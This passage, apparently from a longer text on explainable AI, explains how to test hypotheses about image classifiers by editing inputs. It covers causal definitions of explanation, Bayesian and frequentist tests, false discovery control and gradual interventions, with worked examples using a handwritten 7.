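Real classifiers show large gaps of this kind. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, searched photographs for small sets of pixels that keep the predicted class when the rest of the image is blanked out. On average, these sets made up about 4 per cent of the image. A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a score of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels kept the label, but the score fell to 0.04. A larger set scored about 0.76, more than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must have counted against the label.

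### When either of two strokes is enough

A crossed seven has a short bar across the diagonal as well as the top stroke. Suppose the full figure scores 0.98, and that it scores 0.96 without the bar, 0.90 without the top stroke, and 0.10 without either. The classifier uses both strokes, since either one is enough to keep the score at 0.90 or higher. Someone who erases only one at a time will find that neither is necessary and may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores both.

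Bertossi (2020), in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, describes a score called responsibility that gives features credit in such cases. It uses the sets of features whose joint change flips the output, excluding any set that would still flip it with a feature left out. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, or 0 if no set does. The stroke in the plain 7 has a responsibility of 1, while the top stroke and the bar in the crossed seven each have 1/2.

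Counting only sets of changes that contain no smaller set that flips the output keeps irrelevant features from getting credit. Bertossi gives a table of inputs with three features, each 0 or 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), changing the second feature flips the output. Changing the first and second together also flips it, but the first feature gets no credit because changing the second was enough. Changing all three leaves the output the same, so a larger edit may not flip the output even if it includes a smaller one that does.

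Testing every combination of features soon becomes laborious. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty sets. A person who asks what-if questions by hand will test only a few of these, and will probably choose features that she already suspects can substitute for each other.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. In *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), researchers divided 5,000 photographs into 49 patches each and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the original score. About 30 per cent of the photographs had two or more such sets that shared at most one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows a photograph with three separate sets of pixels, each enough on its own to produce the label.

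### Halpern's definition of explanation

If either stroke alone would have been enough to produce the output, it is unclear whether "because of the top stroke" explains it. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, answer that it does, using Halpern's 2016 definition of explanation. The definition makes explanation relative to a set of contexts, which for an image classifier are the images the person asking wants to take into account.

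The definition relies on the notion of an actual cause. A set of feature values is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

- The image has those values and the classifier gives that output.
- Changing the values changes the output, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

A set of feature values then explains an output, relative to the chosen contexts, if it meets four conditions:

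- Sufficiency: setting the features to these values produces the output in every context.
- Necessity: in every context that already has both the values and the output, at least one of the values belongs to an actual cause of the output, perhaps together with other features.
- Minimality: no smaller set meets the conditions of sufficiency and necessity.
- Possibility: at least one context has both the values and the output.

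Suppose the contexts for the plain 7 are the four images in the example. The stroke alone does not explain the "7", because it does not produce that output when the diagonal is absent. The stroke and diagonal together do explain it. If we consider only the two images with a diagonal, the stroke alone meets all four conditions. A person who assumes the diagonal is present can therefore correctly say that the stroke explains the "7", even though the stroke without the diagonal scores only 0.30.

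For the crossed seven, let the contexts be the four images with a diagonal and with or without each of the two strokes. The top stroke is sufficient in all of them. In the original image, erasing it alone does not change the output, but it belongs to the pair of strokes, which is an actual cause. The top stroke therefore meets the necessity condition and explains the output by itself, and so does the bar.

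Chockler and Halpern use an election with the same structure, in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Each vote is a separate explanation of the victory. Mothilal and colleagues had earlier adapted Halpern's definition for classifiers, but required the explanation to contain an actual cause. Under that requirement, only the three votes together would explain the victory. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern find it unreasonable to accept only the two pairs combined as an explanation.

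I think this is right for the question "What was enough?", but the word "necessity" can mislead.

Someone told that the top stroke explains the output may expect the output to change when she erases it, but in the crossed seven it does not. For classifiers whose pixels can take any values independently, the necessity condition follows from sufficiency. Chockler and Halpern prove this by supposing that a set of pixel values guarantees a "7" in every possible image, while at least one image gets another output. The smallest change to the original that produces another output must alter a pixel in the set, because otherwise the output would still be "7". That pixel is therefore part of an actual cause.

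The condition matters more when variables depend on one another. In a well-known philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. Her throw still counts as a cause because the definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern imagine two pixels similarly linked, so that switching on the first switches off the second, and note that current programs for explaining image classifiers ignore such connections.

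Few explanations hold in every context, so the definition also has a probabilistic version. A partial explanation has a goodness (α, β). Here α is the probability that the necessity condition holds, given that the values and the output occur, and β is the probability that setting the values produces the output. If the four images of the plain 7 are equally likely, the stroke alone has a goodness of (1, 0.5). If nine images in ten have a diagonal, β rises to 0.9.

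One can also estimate a feature's necessity and sufficiency by searching for input changes that flip the output. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes how Mothilal and colleagues do this. For necessity, they change only that feature. For sufficiency, they hold it fixed and measure how many fewer flips they find than when every feature can change.

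### Features that guarantee an output

Logicians have developed a similar pair of notions. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) illustrates them with Alice, who applies for a loan. She is a woman, has a job, and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and either are male or own property, so it rejects her.

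An abductive explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For Alice's loan rejection, that set is being female and owning no property. As long as both stay the same, changing her job or address cannot get her the loan. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change would alter the output while everything else stays fixed. Alice's rejection has two, her gender and her lack of property, because changing either one would get her the loan. Liu and Lorini count a decision as biased if changing only protected features would alter it, which makes Alice's rejection biased, since gender is protected.

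For the plain 7, the stroke and the diagonal together also guarantee the "7" output across the four images, and removing either one changes the output. "Necessary" in the table at the start of this section corresponds to a contrastive explanation with a single feature. "Sufficient" is weaker than a guarantee, because it requires only that the output stay the same when all other features are removed.

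Pixels that are sufficient for a label against a blank background may not guarantee it, because restoring more of the image can change the label. In one photograph of a ladybird, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that the classifier labelled "ladybug" when everything else was blank. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt", although the classifier labelled the complete photograph "ladybug".

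Kelly and Chockler prove that Halpern's notion, applied to all possible contexts, is equivalent to an abductive explanation. They also prove that checking such explanations is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The explainee can refute a guarantee with a single what-if rerun, but to confirm one by reruns alone, they would have to try every combination of the other features. Ten features that are either present or absent give 1,024 images to try, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴ even if each were only black or white.

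Restricting the set of inputs makes the task easier and often more sensible. Liu and Lorini allow a model to leave out impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. Similarly, someone seeking an explanation could ask which features guarantee a prediction of "7" among figures that a person might plausibly write.

### Outputs that depend on an absence

The absence of a feature can also matter. A 7 has no line along the bottom, whereas a 2 usually does. To test whether the classifier relies on this absence, the explainee has to add the line. If the score for "7" then falls from 0.98 to 0.20, the absence of the line was necessary for the output.

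A classifier of medical scans may report only that something is absent. When it labels a brain scan "tumour", a program can find the region responsible for the label by blanking parts of the scan, but a "no tumour" label has no such region. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) point out in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* that a doctor might describe features of tumours that the scan lacks, but existing programs for explaining classifiers cannot do this.

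Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition covers these cases without modification. An explanation of "no tumour" is a set of pixel values that make this output very likely and that would produce "tumour" if changed, perhaps along with other pixels. But because tumours are rare, poor explanations can score well. For example, a single dark pixel may be bright in another patient's tumour. Most scans with a dark pixel there are labelled "no tumour" because most scans are, and brightening the pixel together with its neighbours would often produce "tumour". The pixel therefore has a high α and a high β, although it explains almost nothing.

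Chockler and Halpern respond by taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. If we know the minimum size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels with smaller gaps would also work. These changes solve the problem of defining an explanation, but not of computing one. Existing programs build explanations by ranking pixels, and a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel obviously ranks above another.

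*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for answering the opposite question, what would make the classifier report a tumour. The method takes a scan labelled "no tumour" and finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour". It collects the pixel values responsible for the second scan's label, then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the first scan towards those values step by step, enlarging the rectangle if the output does not change. The method changed the classifier's output for 85 per cent of 560 brain scans while keeping each edited scan within a set distance of the original. For 277 skin images, with different distance limits, the figure was 67 per cent.

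The program chooses the pixel values, so the results are counterfactual explanations, but a doctor can ask something close to a what-if question by choosing the region. A flip shows that the original output depended on the region not having the new values. The new patch need not look like a tumour to a doctor, because the researchers want to find out what the classifier accepts as one. The program smooths the outline of the patch only after the output has changed, so a hard edge may have contributed to the flip.

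### How often a change is enough

For claims about many inputs, it helps to know how often a change would flip the output. Pearl's probability of sufficiency measures this. For a feature v and an output w, each either 0 or 1, it is

P(w = 1 after do(v = 1) | v = 0, w = 0).

This is the probability that switching the feature on would have switched the output on, in cases where both were off.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) apply the measure to features that people can name. Their method combines the classifier, a generative model that edits images to show chosen features, and a causal model of how the features influence one another. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that labels faces as young or not young. Among people labelled young who did not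 have grey hair, the probability that grey hair would have changed the label was 0.318. The probability was 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing make-up.

Changing only the hair in a single photograph either flips the label or does not, so the figure of 0.318 means that the label flipped for about 480 of the 1,505 photographs. But the probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, so grey hair makes the classifier predict "old" for most men in the sample but not for most women.

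Sufficiency here refers to the new output. Grey hair was sufficient for "old" in those 480 photographs, so not having grey hair was necessary for "young". Likewise, the rerun shows both that the stroke is necessary for a "7" and that erasing it is sufficient for some other output. Bjøru and colleagues note that one claim can be true without the other when a feature has more than two values. For example, replacing a 7's straight top stroke with a wavy one might change the output, while replacing it with a curved one might not. The wavy stroke would then be sufficient for the new output, but the straight stroke would not be necessary for "7".

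The causal model matters when changing one feature would change others. If a person were older, for example, she might also have grey hair or wear glasses. The generative model produced older versions of one woman's photograph. The classifier still labeled her "young" in the version without grey hair or glasses, but "old" in the versions with either or both. The researchers weighted these versions by how likely each was and calculated a probability of 0.121 that being older would have changed her label, compared with 0 when they treated all features as independent.

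These figures depend on the quality of the edits. The pictures with grey hair looked worse than the others, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the flips. The generative model also treats age as either young or old, so when it edits the hair of someone in between, it may also slightly alter their age. That could be enough to flip the prediction for a face near the boundary. The 0.318 is therefore an estimate of the effect of these edits, and the effect of grey hair itself may be smaller.

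### What a network learns about sevens in general

*Why Does It Look There?* offers evidence about how a network distinguishes sevens in general from other digits. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on MNIST and, at regular intervals during training, produced heat maps, which colour the parts of an image to which an explanation method assigns importance. They grouped the patterns the network had learned into 32 types, such as a horizontal stroke at upper centre. Then they used regression, a statistical method, to relate changes in the importance of each type to changes in the scores.

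The same five types occurred in every 7 analysed. The network learned early to separate 7 from 6, a change associated with the upper horizontal stroke and the lower diagonal. Separating 7 from 1 and 9 took longer because those digits share several types with 7. A corner at centre right eventually helped separate 7 from 1.

This gives the person receiving the explanation hypotheses about competing classes as well as about the score. Someone looking at a 7 would probably guess that the top stroke distinguishes it from a 1. The study suggests that the stroke helps distinguish it from a 6, and that the corner may matter more for distinguishing it from a 1.

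The researchers did not obtain these results by erasing a stroke from an image and rerunning the finished network. Training changed the heat maps and the scores at the same time, so the two could vary together even if the highlighted stroke did not produce the score. The researchers say that they assign responsibility rather than causality. They did intervene on the training data, by continuing training without the images that contained a confusing pattern. After one further pass through the data, the network confused 2 and 7 about 10 times on average, compared with about 15 when they kept those images. This intervention produced a different network, so it does not show what the original network would output for a given 7 without its stroke.

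The hypotheses may not carry over to another network either. When the researchers retrained the network with the images in a different order, it began to separate 7 from 2 by a dot at upper centre instead of the corner at centre right. Someone who wants to know whether the corner decides between "7" and "1" therefore has to test the network she is using. She could erase only the left half of the top stroke in one copy of the image and only the corner in another. If "1" scores higher than "7" only when the corner is erased, the result supports the hypothesis that the corner decides between them.

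## Confirming and rejecting a hypothesis

An explainee erases the top stroke of a 7 and reruns the classifier, and the predicted class changes to "1". This doesn't prove her hypothesis that the missing stroke caused the change, because the change could have other causes. How much the change supports her hypothesis depends on how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false.

### The weight of one answer

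Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into a calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that the "7" depends on the stroke, and suppose the explainee starts out undecided, giving H a probability of 0.5. If H is true, she expects a flip with probability 0.9. She allows for some doubt because the stroke may raise the score without deciding the class. If H is false, she still gives a flip a probability of 0.3, since her eraser may leave a smudge that disturbs the classifier. After a flip, the probability of H is

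P(H | flip) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Now suppose she covers the top third of the image with a black box instead. Such a crude edit would flip almost any classifier's output, so a flip has a probability of 0.8 even if H is false. The same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, so she learns almost nothing about H from this flip.

| Edit | Chance of a flip if H is true | Chance of a flip if H is false | Belief in H after a flip | Belief in H after no flip |
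|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful erasure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Black box | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

With the careful erasure, a failed prediction would have changed her confidence in H more than a successful one, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.13. A flip is very likely if H is true, but if H is false, the output could plausibly flip or stay the same.

The weight of the answer is the ratio of the two chances, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. It multiplies the odds, so even odds become 3 to 1. A second, independent answer of the same weight would make them 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Rerunning the same edited image adds no evidence, because the classifier gives the same output. A second image adds some, but less than a factor of 3 if she uses the same eraser, because it may leave the same misleading smudge.

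### Questions that separate rival hypotheses

"H is false" covers many possibilities, and the figure of 0.3 is an average over them. The explainee can often do better by listing the serious rival hypotheses and what each predicts.

| Hypothesis | Whole top stroke erased | Left half of the stroke erased | Same amount of ink erased from the foot of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier needs a long horizontal line | Flip | Flip | No flip |
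| It needs the corner where the strokes meet | Flip | No flip | No flip |
| It needs enough ink, wherever it is | Flip | Could go either way | Flip |

If she erases the whole stroke, as most people would try first, all three hypotheses predict a flip, so a flip would not favour one over another. Erasing only the left half distinguishes the line hypothesis from the corner hypothesis. Suppose a flip has a probability of 0.8 if the line matters and 0.1 if the corner does. If she considered the two equally likely beforehand, a flip makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour of the line. If the class stays "7", the odds become 9 to 2 in favour of the corner. A question is good when the rival hypotheses predict different answers, and she can check whether they do before making any edit.

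*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) frames the problem as a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a model behaves in a certain way, and the alternative hypothesis is that it behaves in some different but plausible way. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of models, and the user has to decide which set the actual model belongs to. A test is worthless if it rejects the null hypothesis equally often for models in both sets, whatever that rate is.

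### Many images and a control edit

The probabilities so far were guesses. An explainee with many images can measure how often an edit flips the class for reasons unrelated to the stroke. To do this, she needs a control edit, which changes the image by a similar amount but leaves the stroke unchanged.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 images that the classifier labels "7" and makes two copies of each. She erases the top stroke from one copy. As a control, she erases the same number of dark pixels from the foot of the diagonal in the other. Erasing the stroke changes the label for 150 images, and the control edit changes it for 30. 20 images are in both groups.

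| | Control edit flips the class | Control edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the stroke flips the class | 20 | 130 |
| Erasing the stroke does not | 10 | 40 |

Sixty images responded in the same way to both edits, so they cannot show which edit has the greater effect. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 140. If the two edits were equally likely to flip an image, these should split roughly evenly, with about 70 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

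(130 − 10)² / (130 + 10) = 14,400 / 140 ≈ 103.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5 per cent of such experiments, so a value of 103 practically rules out chance.

The test value does not measure the size of the difference, so the explainee can compare the rates of flipping, 75 per cent and 15 per cent. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 68. A tiny difference can be significant if there are enough images. Suppose that among 20,000 sevens, 1,100 flip only when the stroke is removed and 1,000 flip only under the control edit. The test gives 4.8, which counts as significant, but the rates differ by half a percentage point.

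The test assumes that the 200 images are independent, so if ten people wrote them all, the value of 103 overstates the evidence. The result also may not hold for other data, such as sevens from writers who cross them, or for other edits, such as blurring the stroke or replacing it with dots.

A useful control edit has to change some pixels. Painting the background colour over an empty part of the image changes none, so it could never flip the classifier's output. But the pixels a control changes may matter to the classifier. If the foot of the diagonal helps to produce a "7", painting over it as a control will cause flips of its own and make the stroke look less important than it is. Using several control edits in different places reduces the risk that one unlucky choice decides the result.

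An average over many images may also not hold for the image that prompted the question. In the example, 50 of the 200 sevens kept their label when the stroke was erased. The average effect can even be zero when the stroke matters in every image, as it would be if erasing the stroke raised the score by 0.3 in half the images and lowered it by 0.3 in the rest. Someone who wants to know about a particular 7 should therefore rerun the classifier on that 7, and use the average mainly to judge how far to trust the edit.

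### When the prediction fails

Suppose the explainee predicted that the score for "7" would fall below 0.5 without the stroke, but it is 0.90. Her hypothesis may be false, but she also relied on several assumptions to derive the prediction, and the mistake could be in any of them. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

One assumption was that the edit removed the whole stroke. If the eraser left a faint grey line, the classifier may still have responded to it. The explainee can enlarge the edited image to look for a trace, or remove the stroke in another way and rerun the classifier. If she finds a trace, the unchanged class should count against the hypothesis much less than the table above suggests. The probability that the class stays "7" might then be 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false, so her belief in the hypothesis should be about 0.46 instead of 0.13.

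She also assumed that no other feature could affect the classifier's output in the same way as the stroke. The short bar across the diagonal of a crossed seven could. She can test this by erasing both at once.

The threshold of 0.5 may also have been wrong. The score of 0.98 came from dividing 98, the classifier's number for "7", by a total of 100 for all ten classes. Suppose that erasing the stroke reduces the 98 to 18 and doesn't change the numbers for the other classes. The score becomes 18/20, or 0.90. The stroke accounted for more than four-fifths of the number for "7", but the score fell by only 0.08 because the numbers for the other classes add up to only 2. The explainee can discover this if she can see the numbers before the division. If not, she can check whether control edits lower the score by as much as 0.08.

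Each of these defences implies a testable prediction. If the classifier relied on the bar once the stroke was erased, erasing both should lower the score sharply. If the score does not fall sharply, that defence fails too. An explainee who lists possible excuses without testing them can keep any hypothesis indefinitely, and people tend to be lenient towards hypotheses they already believe. After several defences have failed, the simplest conclusion is that the stroke made little difference.

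### Testing many features at once

Someone who tests many features will eventually get a false positive. If 20 features have no effect, and each is tested independently with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019), Burns, Thomason and Tansey propose two tests that limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported features that do not matter. They give the example of an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation and a list of the genes behind it. False entries could convince her that the program had identified genes that drive the cancer when it had ignored them.

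To test whether a feature matters, the researchers ask whether the original output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs when something uninformative replaces the feature. For photographs, a generative model supplies the replacement. They don't define an unimportant feature as one that can be changed with no effect at all, because almost any change to a neural network's input alters the output slightly, so no feature would meet that definition.

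Their first method, the Interpretability Randomization Test, replaces the feature K times and reruns the classifier each time. If m of the new inputs score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (K + 1).

If 3 of 100 replacements score as high as the original, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. After testing every feature, the program applies a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is no more than αk/N, where α is the false discovery rate the user will accept. It then reports the first k features. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.70, and α is 0.2. The limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the program reports the first three features.

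The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed feature. If a generative model fills the gap left by the horizontal stroke of a 7 and usually draws a new stroke there, many of the filled images will score about as high as the original. The p-value will then be large, and the test will not identify the stroke as important, even though erasing it would change the predicted class.

Running a generative model thousands of times per feature takes too long for large photographs, so the researchers also devised the One-Shot Feature Test, which replaces each feature only once. The program subtracts the new score from the original and calls the difference z. For a feature that does not matter, z is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The program reports all features with z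 of at least z*, where z* is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with z ≤ −z*) / (number of features with z ≥ z*) ≤ α.

If 40 features lower the score by at least 0.3 when replaced and 3 raise it by at least 0.3, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 0.1, and the program can report all 40 at an α of 0.2. Because of the 1 added to the numerator, the program cannot report fewer than five features at that level, so an explainee who wants to test three features of a single 7 cannot use this method.

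Burns and colleagues checked both tests on artificial data with known answers. They set the limit on the false discovery rate, α, at 0.2, and the rate stayed below it in every setting except one, where it reached 0.212. The share of important features that the tests found varied much more. Both tests found more than 95 per cent when checking for increases in the output of a neural network with independent features. In another program, each feature counted only if its partner was also large. When the features in that program were correlated, the randomization test found none of the important ones and the one-shot test found 2.5 per cent. A test's failure to select a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

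They then applied the one-shot test to 50 photographs and the image classifier Inception v3. Of 222 patches they had selected by hand, 72 were classed as important at an α of 0.2. The mathematical guarantee is weak here because several patches came from each photograph. The proven limit on the false discovery rate is then α times the largest number of patches in any one photograph. At least one photograph must have had five or more patches, so the limit is at least 1, and a false discovery rate can never exceed 1. A better reason to trust the result is that the test exceeded its limit in only one of the simulated settings, and only slightly. The researchers also tried moving patches selected by a program by one pixel horizontally and vertically. On average, about 75 per cent of the patches classed as important in either of two runs were classed as important in both.

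The classifier gave one photograph of an airship a score of 0.970. Replacing the airship with sky lowered the score to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test wrongly identified that patch as important too, because the generative model had filled it with something unrealistic. Controlling the false discovery rate limits errors due to chance, but not errors due to bad edits. The researchers found this one by looking at the picture.

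Someone who tests many features and reports the one with the largest effect will usually overestimate that effect, because it ranked first partly by chance. Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse. Measuring the effect again on new images gives a fairer estimate.

### Error rates and severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has used this kind of reasoning as the basis for a general account of evidence. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A severe test rarely accepts a false hypothesis or rejects a true one.

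The careful erasure at the start of this section accepts a false hypothesis with probability 0.3 and rejects a true one with probability 0.1. The black box also rejects a true hypothesis with probability 0.1, but it accepts a false one with probability 0.8. It is good at detecting that the stroke matters only because it gives the same answer for almost every classifier. Bayes' rule and Mayo's criterion both use these probabilities, so the black box is a poor test by either standard, although Mayo doesn't use prior probabilities.

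Philosophical work on explaining AI has argued that explanations of classifiers should also be tested by methods with known error rates, because an explanation makes a causal claim, and people trust causal claims in science because they have survived such tests. Popular programs such as SHAP give each feature a score but no estimate of how often such scores are misleading. The same criticism applies to someone who makes one edit to an input and trusts the result.

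The classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so the meaning of an error rate is less obvious for a single rerun. The rate describes how often this method of erasing strokes would lead to a wrong conclusion across many images and classifiers. To measure it, we need classifiers for which we already know whether they depend on a given feature.

### Changing a feature by degrees

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks of the same type on photographs of cats and dogs. The first was trained on animals of all colours, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The last two could do well by using fur colour. The second network correctly classified 94 per cent of new pictures of dark cats and light dogs, but only 46 per cent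 of pictures of light cats and dark dogs.

The researchers then asked what each network would output if the fur of a particular animal were darker. They changed the colour gradually with a program that edits photographs according to written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The program produces an image by estimating and removing noise in many steps. At each step it makes one estimate, e₀, without the instruction and another, e₁, with it, and then uses

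e₀ + s(e₁ − e₀).

The number s sets the strength of the edit. Raising it from about 1 to 15 gradually turns a light dog into a dark one. The researchers ran each network on the whole series of pictures.

They summarise the response in a number called the expected property gradient magnitude, or property gradient for short. It is the average size of the change in output per step along the series, whether the output rises or falls. Suppose we fade out the stroke of a 7 in four steps and the scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15. Taking simple differences between neighbours, we get 0.01, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.25, so the property gradient is about 0.21. With only two pictures, it is the size of the difference between the two scores.

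The intermediate pictures matter when the classifier's output changes and then changes back. Penzel and Denzler imagine turning a young person's brown hair grey and then white. An age classifier might predict "old" when the hair is grey, but "young" again when it is completely white, because some young people bleach their hair. If the score for "young" went from 0.9 to 0.3 and back to 0.9, comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect, but the property gradient would be 0.6.

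Random fluctuations also produce a high property gradient, so the researchers added a significance test. It shuffles the outputs 10,000 times, recalculates the property gradient each time, and checks whether the value for the true order is unusual at the 0.01 level. For the fading stroke, the true order gives 0.21, whereas the order 0.98, 0.15, 0.97, 0.40, 0.90 gives 0.68. Smooth changes stand out because the jumps between neighbouring outputs are unusually small compared with those in the shuffled orders. The test therefore detects whether the output follows the order of the series, even if the output changes very little. It cannot distinguish the effect of darker fur from that of an artefact that grows steadily with the strength of the edit.

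For one photograph of a light dog, the results were as follows.

| Network | Property gradient for fur colour | Flip? | Property gradient for background brightness | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

The test correctly identifies fur colour, whose property gradient is at least ten times that of the background in every network. But all six results are significant, including the 0.00006, so significance alone would not have distinguished fur from background. The property gradient does not separate the networks well either, since it is about 10 per cent lower for the unbiased network than for the biased ones, although only the biased ones flipped. Averages over all the dark cats in the test set separated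 them better, at 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

The editing program often failed to edit backgrounds correctly. According to the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior*, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal. The researchers therefore used a simple formula to darken or brighten the edges of the pictures. Even then, the unbiased network labelled some dogs as cats when the edit was strong, perhaps because the darkening also affected the dog.

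The researchers also used the property gradient to predict whether changing the fur colour would change a network's output. Its predictions were right for 84 and 82 per cent of pictures with the two biased networks, compared with 68 and 67 per cent for the best heat map methods. The property gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it is calculated from the network's outputs on the same series of pictures used to check whether the output changes.

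A second experiment concerned a known fault in a public collection of skin photographs. Some pictures of harmless moles show colourful patches stuck on the skin nearby, so a network can learn to associate patches with harmlessness. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network, each once on data in which half the harmless moles had patches and once on data without any. They then took ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that the networks had classified correctly, and blended in patches that they made gradually more opaque. They used five patches for each photograph.

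The property gradient was between 0.0021 and 0.0053 for the networks trained with patches, and at most 0.0006 for those trained without them. Three of the four networks trained with patches flipped, on average, from "melanoma" to "harmless" as the patch appeared. The networks trained without patches serve as a control because they received the same edited pictures. If the blending itself had caused the flips, they should have responded strongly too.

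In the third experiment, the researchers rotated a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each from every side, so they didn't need to edit the images artificially. They gave the photographs and ten descriptions of each animal to CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well an image matches a text. The property gradients ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0018, and all were significant. The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front and back. But CLIP matched every toy to the right animal throughout the rotation, so the angle affected the strength of the match without changing the predicted class.

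The effect of an edit on one picture may not carry over to others. The researchers turned a young person's hair grey and tested age-predicting networks before training and after each of 100 rounds of training. For one type of network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, the prediction flipped in 86 of the 101 tests. The networks hardly responded to the same edit on a picture of another young person. The supplement suggests that the second person's make-up may have outweighed the hair colour. Someone who had tested only the second picture would have concluded that hair colour makes no difference to these networks.

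The method also tests only properties that someone has thought of. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this and suggest combining the method with others that search for candidate properties. They also want people to inspect the edited pictures, since the editing program is not guaranteed to change the right property.

### Explanations as hypotheses

If answers can mislead, the output of an explanation method may not be an explanation. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, argue that lists of important features and counterfactual explanations are only raw material for explanations. They base this on Peirce's later view of inquiry as a cycle, in which abduction suggests a hypothesis, deduction works out what would follow from it, and induction tests these consequences against experience. Abduction alone adds nothing to knowledge, since its hypothesis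 still has to be tested.

On this view, a report that the top stroke has high importance is a hypothesis, like the explainee's own suspicion about it, and needs the same kind of test. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen also reject the common description of abduction as choosing the best explanation, because deciding which hypothesis fits best requires evidence from testing. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) similarly observe that people usually treat abduction as a single act of reasoning, and propose studying it as a skill that people can learn.

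Medianovskyi and Pietarinen allow one exception. If people can try their own input values with acceptable effort, they may not always need a separate step of abduction. This seems to overestimate what-if questions. There are far too many possible edits to try them all, so people still have to guess which ones are worth making.

Medianovskyi and Pietarinen also point out that a correct result may still be a poor explanation for the person who receives it. A bank's program might tell an applicant that she would get the loan if she were the same age but had a higher degree. That may be true of the classifier, but she would be years older by the time she earned the degree. Filtering out such answers takes common sense, which the classifier's data do not contain. They hope that machines will eventually do more of this work, but do not say how.

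In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues go beyond single hypotheses and treat the classifier as the subject of a scientific theory. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a theory should fit what people can observe but need not be true about what they cannot. They require that a theory of a classifier agree with every output observed so far, predict outputs for new inputs well enough for the user's purposes, and be open to revision when a new output contradicts it. If several theories meet these requirements, the user may choose the most useful one.

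Their program, CoBoT, builds theories out of boxes. Each box is a rule that gives a class and a range for each of several features. For the digits, one rule might be that figures with a top stroke 6 to 12 pixels long and a slant of 10 to 30 degrees get the label "7". If the classifier labels even one new figure in this range "1", the program rejects the rule but keeps the rest of the theory. It removes the box and puts each figure observed in it into a tiny box of its own. It then merges neighbouring boxes of the same class as long as the result does not overlap any other box.

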